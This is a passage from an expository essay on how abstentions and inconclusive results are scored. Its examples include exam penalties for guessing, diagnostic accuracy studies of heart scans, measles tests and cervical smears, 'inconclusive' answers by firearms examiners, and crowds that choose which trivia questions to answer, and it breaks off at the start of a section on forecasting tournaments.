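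In *How to score a multiple choice test?*, Direr reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of the best marking scheme. A blank should earn some marks on a short test, to discourage guessing, but lose marks on a long one, where luck evens out over many questions and even weak answers help to estimate ability. In simulations, number-right scoring was efficient only with more than 80 questions. Both standard methods needed about 30 percent more questions to match the best scheme's accuracy.

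Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal (2007), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, also used simulations and recommended a fairly high penalty for wrong answers. They acknowledge that the penalty disadvantages students who dislike risk, but find this effect small compared with the guessing error it prevents. Their conclusion depends on how much caution varies among real students, which is what the medical studies dispute. Frary's advice depends more on the particular exam. Formula scoring may be worthwhile on a difficult test with a low pass mark, where many candidates would otherwise guess blindly, but it offers little in an ordinary classroom test on material most students have learned.

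Some medical educators defend the "don't know" option on other grounds. Doctors need to recognize the limits of their knowledge, so these educators think a score that partly reflects self-assessment measures something useful. But the usual formula suits this purpose badly, because it rewards a student for answering with a one-in-three chance of being right, and few patients would want a doctor to act on those odds. A heavier penalty or certainty-based marking would come closer to the standard a doctor should apply.

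The case for answering is stronger when the aim is to estimate a group's average. If 100 students each answer the 20 questions on which they have ruled out one option, most of the luck cancels out, and the standard deviation due to luck falls from 2.8 marks for one student to about 0.3 for the class average. If they all leave those questions blank, the average is still 2.2 marks too low.

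## How diagnostic studies count inconclusive results

Researchers studying a medical test decide how to count inconclusive results, and they can do so after the results are in, whereas students know before an exam starts how a blank answer will be scored. The researchers' choice can change the test's published accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a new test with a reference standard, which is the best available way to find out who has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative. Neither definition covers results that are neither positive nor negative. Some tests have produced such results up to 40 percent of the time, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a reporting guide for researchers.

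Suppose a study tests 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients.

| Test result | Diseased patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 70 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 20 |
| Negative | 10 | 75 |

The accuracy of this test depends on what the researchers do with the middle row.

| Inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Counted as errors | 70% | 75% |
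| Counted as positive | 90% | 75% |
| Counted as negative | 70% | 95% |

A doctor could follow either of the last two rules by treating everyone with an inconclusive result as ill, or everyone as well. The rule that counts all inconclusive results as errors describes the worst case. No doctor could follow it, because it treats the diseased patients as negative and the healthy ones as positive, and the doctor doesn't yet know which patients are diseased. In the best case, the test would have classified all 40 correctly, for a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. As in the town survey, the gap between the worst and best cases equals the share of missing answers.

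### Kinds of inconclusive result

Simel and colleagues proposed the three-row table in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987), giving researchers six cells instead of the usual four. They also distinguished three kinds of inconclusive result. A result is uninterpretable when the test did not work properly, for example because the urine sample was contaminated. Intermediate and indeterminate results come from tests that worked, and they differ in how much they reveal about whether the patient has the disease.

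The usual measure of how much a result changes the odds of disease is the likelihood ratio, the share of diseased patients who get that result divided by the share of healthy patients who get it. In the example, the ratio is 14 for a positive result (70/5) and about 0.13 for a negative one (10/75). An intermediate result has a ratio between those two. An indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds of disease. The inconclusive results in the example are indeterminate, since 20 percent of each group had one. If 30 percent of the diseased patients and 15 percent of the healthy ones had one, the ratio would be 2, and an inconclusive result would be modest evidence of disease.

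In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues group inconclusive results by whether they are valid. Uninterpretable and missing results are invalid, and repeating the test may produce a usable result. Intermediate and indeterminate results are valid, and repeating the test should produce much the same reading. They would put only valid results in the three-row table and report invalid results separately, with their causes.

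The cause of an inconclusive result affects how much repeating the test helps. If the 40 inconclusive results in the example were all random equipment failures, and the clinic repeated those tests once with the same chances as before, it would have 84 positives, 12 negatives and 4 failures among the diseased, and 6 positives, 90 negatives and 4 failures among the healthy. Even with the remaining failures counted as errors, sensitivity would rise from 70 to 84 percent and specificity from 75 to 90 percent. If the 40 patients instead had borderline readings, a repeat would resolve few of them.

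Many published studies do not give readers enough detail to make this distinction. Shinkins and colleagues looked at 22 reviews of reporting quality, covering 1,156 studies, and found that only 35 percent of the studies adequately reported whether they had inconclusive results. The figure ranged from 0 to 66 percent across reviews, possibly because the reviewers applied the standard differently.

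### Unreadable heart scans

Much of the argument over how to count inconclusive results has been about coronary CT angiography, a scan that shows whether the heart's arteries have narrowed. Calcium deposits can make part of an artery unreadable. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) lists four ways researchers have dealt with this: counting the unreadable part as narrowed, counting it as clear, leaving it out, or leaving out the whole patient.

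In 2012, Schütz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey published an analysis of these scans, which Schütz also reports in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013). They found 120 suitable studies. *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) reports that 109 of them had unreadable results. Only 26 studies, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail for a three-row table.

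Schütz and his colleagues recommended counting unreadable scans as errors, a rule they called intention to diagnose. The name is adapted from the intention-to-treat principle in drug trials, under which researchers analyze all patients in their assigned groups, including those who stopped taking the drug. Leaving out unreadable scans could make a test look better than it is, just as leaving out those patients could for a drug.

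Pooled sensitivity was 98.2 percent without the unreadable scans and 92.7 percent when they counted as errors. Counting them as errors also lowered the likelihood ratio of a positive scan from 9.1 to 4.4, so a positive result was about half as strong an indication of disease.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalyzed the 26 studies under all four rules. Their estimate of sensitivity under intention to diagnose is a percentage point lower, probably because they used a slightly different statistical model.

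| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive scans that are right | Negative scans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 97.8% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 90.9% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 92.1% |

Doctors often use a scan like this to rule out disease, so the last column matters most to them. When unreadable scans are left out, about 2 percent of patients with a negative scan turn out to have narrowed arteries. Under intention to diagnose the figure is about 9 percent, but most of the increase comes from diseased patients with unreadable scans. A doctor would be unlikely to tell those patients that their arteries were clear. Counting unreadable scans as positive is closer to what would happen if the hospital sent all these patients for further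 tests. Under that rule, a negative scan is as reliable as it is when unreadable scans are left out, but specificity falls by more than 11 points because more healthy patients have unnecessary follow-up tests.

### Whether intention to diagnose is too harsh

Ma and colleagues object that the intention-to-diagnose approach, which counts inconclusive results as errors, understates accuracy. If a scanner fails at random for 10 percent of patients, counting those failures as errors multiplies both sensitivity and specificity by 0.9. A test with 70 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity when the scanner works would appear to have 63 percent sensitivity and 81 percent specificity.

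Ma and colleagues checked this by simulating 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies each. With 10 percent of results missing, the intention-to-diagnose approach understated sensitivity and specificity by about 12 percent of their true values, while leaving out the missing results gave almost exactly the right values. Leaving them out remained accurate when the failure rate was 10 percent among diseased patients and 20 percent among healthy ones, because sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients and specificity only from healthy ones. But dropping more healthy than diseased patients made the disease look about 10 percent more common than it was, so a positive result seemed slightly more trustworthy than it should have. They therefore recommend a model that includes patients with missing results when it estimates how common the disease is.

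In all of these simulations, a patient's chance of a missing result depended only on whether they had the disease. The simulations can't show whether this assumption holds for heart scans. It would fail if the patients who are hardest to scan are also the hardest to classify. Suppose the 20 diseased patients with inconclusive results in the first example have mild disease, and the test would have caught only half of them. Its sensitivity would then be 80 percent, roughly midway between the figures obtained by leaving these patients out and by counting them as errors. Stahlmann and colleagues warn of this problem with borderline results in particular, because leaving them out removes people whose disease has not fully developed and keeps the clear cases.

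The disagreement is partly about what the accuracy figure is for. In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should choose the clinical question before the study begins, then pick a rule for each kind of event that could disrupt the test. They illustrate this with an imaginary study of CT scans for lung cancer. If a patient stops the scan because of claustrophobia, that reveals nothing about their lungs, so researchers might estimate what the scan would have shown. Shortness of breath may be a symptom of the cancer, so a scan that ends early for that reason could count as positive. If a patient coughs and blurs the image, the radiologist can interpret the blurred image, since patients will cough in ordinary practice too. Researchers who want to penalize a test for failing can count the event as an error, which Fierenz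 and colleagues call the setback strategy.

Evans, Pennello and colleagues use "intention to diagnose" for a broader principle in *Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies* (*The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, 2025). It requires researchers to distinguish equivocal results from invalid ones and to handle each according to whether the study concerns the test's performance in practice or its scientific accuracy. They recommend estimating accuracy for each purpose. This answers much of the objection from Ma and colleagues, because a random equipment failure no longer has to count against a test's scientific accuracy, though it can still count against its usefulness.

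Other researchers still use the stricter rule. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions* applies it to lung biopsies that removed too little tissue to examine, which Shinkins and colleagues would call invalid results. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applies it to ChatGPT's classification of 300 masses in or near the ovaries, of which 155 were malignant. The main analysis counts ChatGPT's inconclusive answers as mistakes, and a second analysis leaves them out.

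### What each rule rewards

Counting inconclusive results as errors works like number-right scoring in an exam. A test can never score better by returning an inconclusive result, so its developer has a strong incentive to make it return a positive or negative one. Excluding inconclusive results is like grading students only on the questions they chose to answer. The developer can then raise the published accuracy by calling more of the difficult cases inconclusive.

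Landsheer's comparison of ways to set the limits of an inconclusive range shows how large this effect can be. It uses a blood test for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease, in 75 carriers and 134 other women. With a single cut-off, the test classifies 83 percent of the women correctly. A stricter method uses two cut-offs, with only 5 percent of carriers below the lower one and only 5 percent of the other women above the upper one. Accuracy among the women who get an answer rises to just under 90 percent, but 53 percent of the women get none, so only about 42 percent of all the women get a correct answer, half as many as before. Another method sets aside only the readings where the two groups overlap most, which leaves 20 percent without an answer.

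Shinkins and colleagues suggest reporting the share of all patients whom a test classifies correctly, which they call the test's effectiveness. They point out that readers may overlook an unfamiliar statistic, and that researchers pooling several studies usually collect only sensitivity and specificity.

### When an inconclusive result is evidence

In measles research, the same choice affects estimates of how many people are immune. Laboratories can measure protective antibodies with a slow, expensive reference method or with a quick commercial kit that has an equivocal range. Lutz, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of measles IgG enzyme immunoassays (EIA) versus plaque reduction neutralization test*, reviewed studies that used both. Six studies gave enough detail to reclassify the equivocal readings, which made up 2 to 30 percent of samples. Reclassifying them changed sensitivity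 by up to 35.3 percentage points and specificity by up to 36.5.

The highest rate of equivocal readings came from a study of 210 blood samples from vaccinated Kenyan infants. According to the reference method, 178 had protective antibody levels and 32 did not. The kit gave an equivocal reading for 61 of those 178 samples and 2 of the other 32.

| Equivocal readings | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
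| Left out | 49% | 100% |
| Counted as errors | 32% | 94% |
| Counted as positive | 66% | 94% |
| Counted as negative | 32% | 100% |

An equivocal reading was about five and a half times as common among protected infants as among unprotected ones, so it was fairly good evidence of immunity. Leaving these readings out discards that evidence. Counting them as negative misclassifies 61 of the 63 and lowers the estimated share of protected infants from 57 to 27 percent, when the true share in the sample was 85 percent. These figures overstate the problem for a typical population, because the researchers tested all the negative, weak and unusual samples but only some of the strongly positive ones.

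Treating an equivocal reading as negative can make sense when testing an individual patient for immunity, because wrongly concluding that the patient isn't immune does little harm. Lutz and colleagues note that errors in both directions matter when a government estimates a population's immunity. If the estimate is too low, the government may pay for an unnecessary vaccination campaign, and if it is too high, an outbreak may come as a surprise.

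The equivocal range can also contain mostly people without the condition. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test* pools studies of a test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections. Counting equivocal scores as positive raised sensitivity from 91 to 92 percent and lowered specificity from 92 to 82 percent.

A doctor may have good reason to treat an inconclusive result as positive. Shinkins and colleagues describe a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which 111 patients, or 15 percent, had a valid but inconclusive scan. When these scans were excluded, 99 percent of positive results were correct. Counting them as positive lowered that to 58 percent. The published percentages imply that only about one in ten of these patients had cancer, compared with about one in five of all patients in the study, so an inconclusive scan was mild evidence against cancer. It still counted as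 positive because missing a cancer is so harmful that these patients would need a further examination anyway, with a rigid tube inserted into the bladder. The 58 percent figure is the better guide to how many people would have that examination without having cancer.

### Pathologists who can decline to commit

A laboratory kit has a fixed equivocal range, but a person reading a slide or a scan decides case by case whether the evidence is clear enough. In cervical screening, a pathologist can call a smear normal, report low-grade or high-grade changes, or use one of two labels for uncertain cases. The first is for abnormal cells "of undetermined significance", and the second is for cases where high-grade changes cannot be excluded.

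*Accuracy of cervical cytology* covers 100 smears from Norway, 20 from each original diagnostic category. Follow-up found high-grade disease in 32 of the women, including one with cancer.

| Original diagnosis | Women | Biopsies | High-grade disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetermined significance | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| Low-grade changes | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| High-grade changes not excluded | 20 | 20 | 10 |
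| High-grade changes | 20 | 20 | 18 |

High-grade disease turned up in 5 percent of women with the first uncertain label and 50 percent of women with the second, compared with 32 percent of the whole sample. If the pathologists had used a single "inconclusive" label for both groups, the rate would have been 11 in 40, or about 28 percent, so close to the overall rate that the label would have seemed to contain almost no information.

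The table also allows a rough estimate of the results if the 20 smears with the second label had to be classed as positive or negative. Counting them as positive gives a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 82 percent for high-grade disease, but 10 women without high-grade disease have a biopsy. Counting them as negative gives a sensitivity of 56 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, but 10 women with the disease are missed. These figures probably overstate sensitivity, because nobody took biopsies from the women with normal smears and any disease among them could have gone unnoticed. A real screening program would also have a far higher proportion of normal smears.

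This calculation assumes that pathologists forced to choose would move every doubtful case in the same direction. They would actually look again and divide the cases as well as they could, which might be more accurate than either rule. To measure any improvement, researchers would need the same pathologists to read the same slides with and without the uncertain labels. Peirce and Jastrow removed the equivalent option from judgments of weight by forbidding the answer "equal".

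A second look resolves some doubtful smears. Rekhi, Ajit and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of atypical squamous cells on conventional cytology smears*, reviewed 74 smears from an Indian screening program that had first been labeled "undetermined". They kept that label for 49, changed 12 to normal and classed nine as low-grade. Another 568 of the program's 9,190 smears were unsatisfactory, so smears that could not be read properly were far more common than readable ones that left the pathologist undecided.

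Pathologists also differ in how readily they use these labels. When four of them read the 100 Norwegian smears, the number they called normal ranged from 15 to 39. *Atypical Squamous Cells of Undetermined Significance* cites comparisons in which laboratories gave the "undetermined" label to between 1.6 and 9 percent of smears. Some of that variation may come from differences between the women tested, but some probably comes from different thresholds for committing to a diagnosis. At the time, more than two million American women a year received the "undetermined" label, and doctors disagreed about how to follow them up.

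### "Inconclusive" in forensic science

Forensic examiners who compare fingerprints or bullets can also answer "inconclusive", and researchers disagree about whether to count that answer as an error. In a 2014 study by David Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory, 218 firearms examiners compared cartridge cases fired from the same gun or from different guns. For the different-gun pairs, the examiners gave 1,421 correct exclusions, 22 false matches and 735 inconclusive answers. False matches made up 1.0 percent of these answers, or 1.5 percent with the inconclusive ones left out. If the inconclusive answers also count as errors, the error rate is 35 percent.

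Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" when the evidence is good enough for a conclusion has made a mistake. If studies never count such answers as errors, examiners who know they are being tested can keep their error rates low by answering "inconclusive" on difficult pairs. Defenders of the practice reply that "inconclusive" is the right answer when the marks don't contain enough detail, and that counting it as an error would push examiners to guess when a guess could send someone to prison.

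Examiners in the Ames study answered "inconclusive" for about 34 percent of the different-gun pairs but only 1 percent of the same-gun pairs, so the answer was strong evidence that the cartridges came from different guns. A jury that heard only the word "inconclusive" could not know this, and the defendant could lose evidence that pointed towards innocence.

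## Crowds whose members choose their questions

On prediction markets, Wikipedia and many other online platforms, people pick what they work on, so each answer comes from someone who chose to give it. A pathologist, by contrast, has to report something for every slide, even if only "undetermined". Letting people choose could make a crowd more accurate if they pick what they know best, but it could also leave some questions with few or no answers.

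In 2018 Stephen Bennett, Aaron Benjamin, Percy Mistry and Mark Steyvers published a direct test, which Bennett's dissertation *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (2020) reprints in full. They recruited 166 people on Mechanical Turk to answer two-option trivia questions. Half the people saw 100 fairly easy questions and half saw 100 harder ones, in blocks of 20. Everyone rated how difficult each question looked. In each half, 39 people then chose five questions to answer from every block, while the other 44 answered five that the researchers assigned at random.

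A second experiment reused the easy questions with 118 new people. Some were assigned questions and some chose five per block, as before. Others could answer as many or as few as they "felt they could answer well".

The researchers measured the crowds' performance in three ways. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which most of those who answered were right, with a tie counting as half. The average share correct is the percentage of right answers to each question, averaged over all questions. The head-to-head figure is the percentage of questions on which the choosers had a larger share of right answers than the people with assigned questions, excluding questions where the shares were equal.

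In the table, the choosers' figure comes first and the Bayes factor is in parentheses. A Bayes factor of 5 means the results are five times as likely if choice makes a difference as if it makes none, and a factor of 0.2 means the reverse.

| Choosers against people with assigned questions | Majority accuracy | Average share correct | Head-to-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, easy, chose 5 of 20 | 82.5% v. 73.0% (1.9) | 79.1% v. 67.4% (4,847) | 73.5% (1,665) |
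| Experiment 1, hard, chose 5 of 20 | 58.5% v. 46.0% (4.0) | 56.9% v. 49.5% (4.0) | 60.8% (1.2) |
| Experiment 2, easy, chose 5 of 20 | 76.0% v. 78.5% (0.13) | 73.8% v. 68.6% (0.61) | 64.8% (6.2) |
| Experiment 2, easy, chose any number | 82.0% v. 78.5% (0.15) | 76.1% v. 68.6% (72) | 73.6% (4,504) |

The evidence from majority accuracy is weak even where the difference is large, because this measure does not account for the size of the majority. If 80 percent of one crowd and 70 percent of another get a question right, both crowds score one point. The other two measures reflect such differences, and they provide strong evidence in favor of choice in two of the four comparisons.

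Majority accuracy also varied a lot by chance. Between the two experiments, it rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent for people assigned easy questions and fell from 82.5 to 76.0 percent for people who chose five questions per block, although neither group's procedure had changed. Averaged over both experiments, it was 79.3 percent for choosers and 75.8 percent for the assigned group, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 9.5 in the first experiment.

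People who could answer as many questions as they liked answered 44 on average, though they could have stopped much sooner, since everyone was paid one dollar however many questions they answered. This crowd gave about 50% more answers than the crowd with assigned questions, which probably helped its majority accuracy. The average share of correct answers is better evidence that free choice helped, because giving more answers does not by itself raise it.

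### The questions nobody chose

When people had to choose five easy questions per block, seven of the 100 got no answers in either experiment. One of the hard questions also went unanswered, but none did when people could choose any number.

The researchers gave the crowd half a point for each unanswered question, the average score from tossing a coin. In *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control*, Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers (2017) had counted the same seven unanswered questions in the first experiment as errors, and the choosers still led by 79 to 73 percent. But if the unanswered questions in the second experiment also count as errors, the choosers' score there falls to 72.5 percent, and both crowds average just under 76 percent over the two experiments.

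Counting a question nobody answered as an error seems too harsh, because the organizer could toss a coin to answer it. An organizer who prefers no answer to a coin toss could instead report coverage separately from accuracy. In both experiments, the members who chose their questions covered 93 percent of the full set. Their majority was right on about 85 percent of the covered questions in the first experiment and 78 percent in the second.

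It may be better to let people choose their questions first and then assign whatever is left. Bennett and colleagues created a similar hybrid crowd by adding one answer from the assigned group to each question that nobody had chosen, and it performed well across the whole set. Bennett's team later steered people towards neglected questions in a forecasting tournament.

### Why choice helps, and when it stops helping

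People mostly chose questions that everyone found easy. The correlation between a question's average difficulty rating and how often people chose it was about −0.9. Choosing easy questions raises each person's score but doesn't necessarily improve the crowd's answers, because extra answers don't help on a question the crowd would have got right anyway. In the first experiment, choice raised the average person's accuracy on the easy set by 19 percentage points, from 67 to 86 percent. When each question counted equally, the average share of correct answers rose by only 12 points.

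Letting people choose their questions can improve the answer to a particular question only if those who choose it know more about it than others do. There is some evidence that they did. People chose 38 to 39 percent of the questions that they had rated as easier than the average person did, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random. This may overstate the effect. If most people find a question very easy and a few find it hard, most difficulty ratings are below the average, so the comparison includes many questions that were easy for nearly everyone. But Bennett and colleagues also compared accuracy question by question, and people who had chosen a question did better on it than people who had been assigned it.

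The difficulty ratings were useful even when people could not choose their questions. From the assigned group's answers, the researchers kept only those from people who had rated the question as easy. These answers were right more often than the same number picked at random, and more often than the full set. An organizer could therefore get some of the benefit of letting people choose by asking everyone how hard a question looks and ignoring answers from those who find it difficult.

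Bennett and colleagues also built a statistical model of how people choose questions. In this model, a person believes they know an answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ + η)), where θ is the person's view of their own knowledge and η is how familiar the question seems. Someone with θ = 0 has a 50 percent chance of believing they know the answer when η is 0, and an 88 percent chance when η is 2. People then pick five questions from each block, favoring those they think they know. Each question has one accuracy rate for people who believe they know the answer and another for people who don't, such as 80 and 40 percent.

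The fitted model predicted that people who chose their questions would be right 79 percent of the time and people with assigned questions 67 percent. The prediction for assigned questions matched the data, but people who chose were right 86 percent of the time, so the model underestimates how well people choose questions.

The researchers used the model to simulate other conditions. When questions varied more in difficulty, people who chose their questions became more accurate individually but less accurate as a crowd, because they all avoided the same hard questions. The crowd with assigned questions was hardly affected. When people varied more in skill, both crowds became more accurate, and a wide range of difficulty did less harm to the accuracy of the crowd that chose its questions, presumably because a few very knowledgeable people still answered the hard ones.

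### Questions that people answer confidently and wrongly

The model allows people to be wrong about what they know. On some questions, people who think they know the answer are less accurate than people who don't, so letting people choose their questions means the less accurate group is more likely to answer.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found that people are more confident when they give the popular answer, even when it is wrong. They were more confident in their right answers on general-knowledge questions that most people got right, and in their wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat (2012) found the same pattern when people matched words, remembered sentences and judged what they saw, although they had no information about other people's answers.

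Suppose 60 of 100 people would get a question wrong. If half of them are confident enough to answer, but only 30 percent of the other 40 are, the vote is 30 to 12 for the wrong answer. Letting people abstain has lowered the share of correct answers from 40 to 29 percent. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested a similar rule by pairing people's answers on a computer and keeping the more confident answer from each pair. The rule beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but made results worse on questions that most got wrong.

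Paying people to admit uncertainty does not solve the problem. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) gave 52 students five questions, each with two options and an "I am not sure" button. A right answer earned ten tokens, "I am not sure" earned six and a wrong answer earned nothing, so choosing an answer earned more on average only if a student had more than a 60 percent chance of being right. The researchers published the shares of wrong and uncertain first answers, and the last column is calculated from them.

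| Question | Right | Wrong | "I am not sure" | Accuracy of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a film character | 37% | 8% | 55% | 82% |
| Whether a picture has more black or white dots | 25% | 16% | 59% | 61% |
| Whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 41% | 27% | 32% | 60% |
| How long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets | 41% | 35% | 24% | 54% |
| Which cards to turn over to test a rule | 25% | 46% | 29% | 35% |

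The card puzzle is to decide which of four cards, marked 3, 8, red and brown, to turn over to test the claim that every card with an even number is red on the other side. Most people who answered chose the 8 and the red card. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, because an even number on the back of the brown card would disprove the claim.

The picture of dots was just as hard, judging by the 25 percent of first answers that were right, but most students recognized that they couldn't tell. Forcing an answer wouldn't have produced a correct majority on the card puzzle either, because about 60 percent of all the answers would have been wrong if the unsure students had tossed coins.

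Students who admitted uncertainty were easier to correct. All the students answered each question ten times and saw a summary of other students' answers between rounds. Across the five questions, those who were unsure at first ended up right about half the time, while those who began with a wrong answer ended up right about a quarter of the time. On the card puzzle, though, the overall share of right answers rose only from 25 to 27 percent.

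According to the 2018 paper, choice could make a crowd less accurate on misleading questions, but such questions are rare. The paper's harder set probably included quite a few, since the majority answer among people with assigned questions was right only 46 percent of the time. Choice still raised that figure to 58.5 percent, so any harm on misleading questions was smaller than the benefit on the others. The published averages don't show how choice affected accuracy on the misleading questions alone.

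### Screening the people who answer

If some people are poor judges of what they know, an organizer can try to identify them in advance. Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, gave reasoning problems to 95 people from an online panel. When a conclusion was both valid and believable, or neither, people judged it correctly 92 percent of the time. When validity and believability conflicted, as when a believable conclusion did not follow from the premises, they were right only 36 percent of the time. The researchers then drew random groups of up to 25 people and took each group's most common answer. When the most popular answer overall was wrong, larger groups were more likely to choose it.

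Participants also received four puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, like the widget question. Only 35 solved at least two, but groups drawn from those 35 reasoned substantially better than groups drawn from all participants.

In a follow-up to the trivia experiments, Bennett and Steyvers screened people with questions that have no answer, such as whether the main symptom of "Seradot's disease", which does not exist, is a fever or a rash. They mixed six such questions with 94 real ones and let 35 people skip any of them. People skipped 43 percent of the unanswerable questions and 8 percent of the real ones. Those who skipped more of the unanswerable questions were more accurate on the real ones, with a correlation of 0.48.

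| Unanswerable questions skipped | People | Average share correct on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 35 | 73.2% |
| At least 2 | 21 | 76.1% |
| At least 4 | 14 | 75.5% |
| All 6 | 7 | 80.7% |

The seven people who skipped all six did better than the full crowd on 70 percent of the real questions. But these figures measure the average share of correct answers, and a smaller crowd can have a higher share while its majority is right less often. If errors were independent and all questions equally hard, the majority of seven people who were each right 80.7 percent of the time would be right 97 percent of the time, and the majority of 35 people who were each right 73.2 percent of the time would be right 99.8 percent of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty and people make the same mistakes, so the full crowd's advantage would be smaller or might disappear. Bennett does not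 report majority accuracy for this experiment.

It is also unclear what the screen measures. People who skipped the unanswerable questions also skipped more of the real ones, with a correlation of 0.66. Some of them may have been cautious, and caution raises people's accuracy on the questions they answer even if they know no more than others. The screen's relationship with standard measures of metacognition was too weak to be conclusive.

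To test whether unanswerable questions were especially useful for selecting a crowd, Bennett and Steyvers built 10,000 other crowds by picking six real questions at random and keeping only the people who got them all right. About a third of these crowds did as well as the one that had skipped the unanswerable questions. In a repeat with 32 new people, only about 2 percent of the random crowds did as well as the people who had skipped all six unanswerable questions, but there were just two such people. The 15 who skipped at least two give a more reliable result, and they averaged 80 percent correct.

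The screen also worked on older data from 92 Israeli students who had answered four-option questions. The full group averaged 57 percent correct, while the 35 students who had skipped at least two unanswerable questions averaged 62 percent. The screen is practical because an organizer can use it before knowing the right answers to the other questions.

### Using "I don't know" votes

Instead of screening people out, an organizer can keep everyone and treat their abstentions as a sign that a question needs more votes. Torre, Nakayama and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Producing knowledge by admitting ignorance*, using photographs of the Gowanus Canal, a heavily polluted waterway in Brooklyn. They gave 94 volunteers five seconds to decide whether an object in each of 31 pictures threatened the environment. Volunteers chose "threat" 46 percent of the time, "no threat" 30 percent and "I don't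 know" 11 percent. They ran out of time on the rest.

The researchers then used these votes to simulate a system that keeps showing a picture to new volunteers until they agree. The system measures disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of votes for each answer, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It stops showing a picture once the picture has at least three votes for "threat" or "no threat" and its entropy is below a chosen limit. It then gives the picture the majority answer among those votes.

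Suppose three volunteers have voted "threat" and three "I don't know". If the system ignores the abstentions, the vote is unanimous, its entropy is 0, and the system stops collecting votes on the picture. If "I don't know" counts as a third answer, the entropy is 0.63. With a limit of 0.5, the system would then show the picture to more volunteers.

Counting the abstentions made the verdicts more accurate when the limit was below 0.5, though the system finished fewer pictures. Above 0.5, counting them made the verdicts less accurate because, the researchers explain, many "I don't know" votes can then look like agreement. The rescaling probably contributes too. A 2–1 vote with no abstentions has an entropy of 0.92 on the two-answer scale but only 0.58 on the three-answer scale, so the system accepts it too early when the limit is loose.

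The study also simulated forced choice by replacing each "I don't know" with a random verdict, which gave almost the same accuracy as ignoring the abstentions. Real volunteers might not have guessed at random. They called objects a threat in 61 percent of their verdicts, although only 35 percent of the pictures showed one. When they pressed "I don't know", the object was harmless 85 percent of the time. If they had guessed instead, and said "threat" as often as in their other verdicts, only about 43 percent of the guesses would have been right. But people who had to choose might have looked more carefully, and only an experiment without the button could measure that.

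The published figures imply that volunteers pressed "I don't know" for about 14 percent of harmless objects and 4 percent of threats. An abstention was therefore evidence that an object was harmless, but the system used it only as a sign of doubt.

### Learning to hold back weak information

People can choose well among trivia questions just by judging what they know. When they decide whether to vote on a single question that someone else may know better, they also have to consider how their vote affects the result. In the lecture-hall experiment by Schlangenotto and colleagues, few students left the vote to the one expert in their group.

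Almost 600 students took part over two days. The researchers calculated from the votes that a group had a 51.1 percent chance of being right, little better than a coin toss. The chance would have been 61.0 percent if everyone had voted for the color they saw, and 97.2 percent if only the expert had voted. Students who voted against the color they had seen outnumbered those who abstained by more than two to one.

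Students abstained more often after talking with their neighbors, but the chance of being right stayed at 51.0 percent. The expert still had only one vote among about thirty, and the rules counted a tie as a loss. Abstaining would have helped only if fewer than about 70 percent of the other non-experts had voted.

Some students seem to have learned why abstaining would help, judging by how they said they would program the robots. Of the 62 students who started or stopped abstaining after the discussion, 50 would have had the robots leave the vote to the expert. Of those 50, 43 had started abstaining, compared with 4 of the other 12. Students who sat near someone who had abstained in the first round were also about 13 percentage points more likely to start, and having several such neighbors made no further difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that students explained the idea to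 each other, since one explanation is enough. But students had chosen their own seats, and the increase in abstentions was small and not statistically significant on the first day, when about two thirds of the seats were empty.

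## Skipped questions in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of events such as an election result or a ceasefire, and organizers score the estimates afterwards. In principle nobody needs to abstain, because someone with no idea whether an event will happen can say 50 percent, much as a student under confidence-based marking can report low confidence. Yet most tournaments let people skip questions, often because there are far more than one person could research. Skipping makes forecasters hard to compare, since they have answered different questions, and it leaves some questions with too few answers to pool.

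### The Brier score

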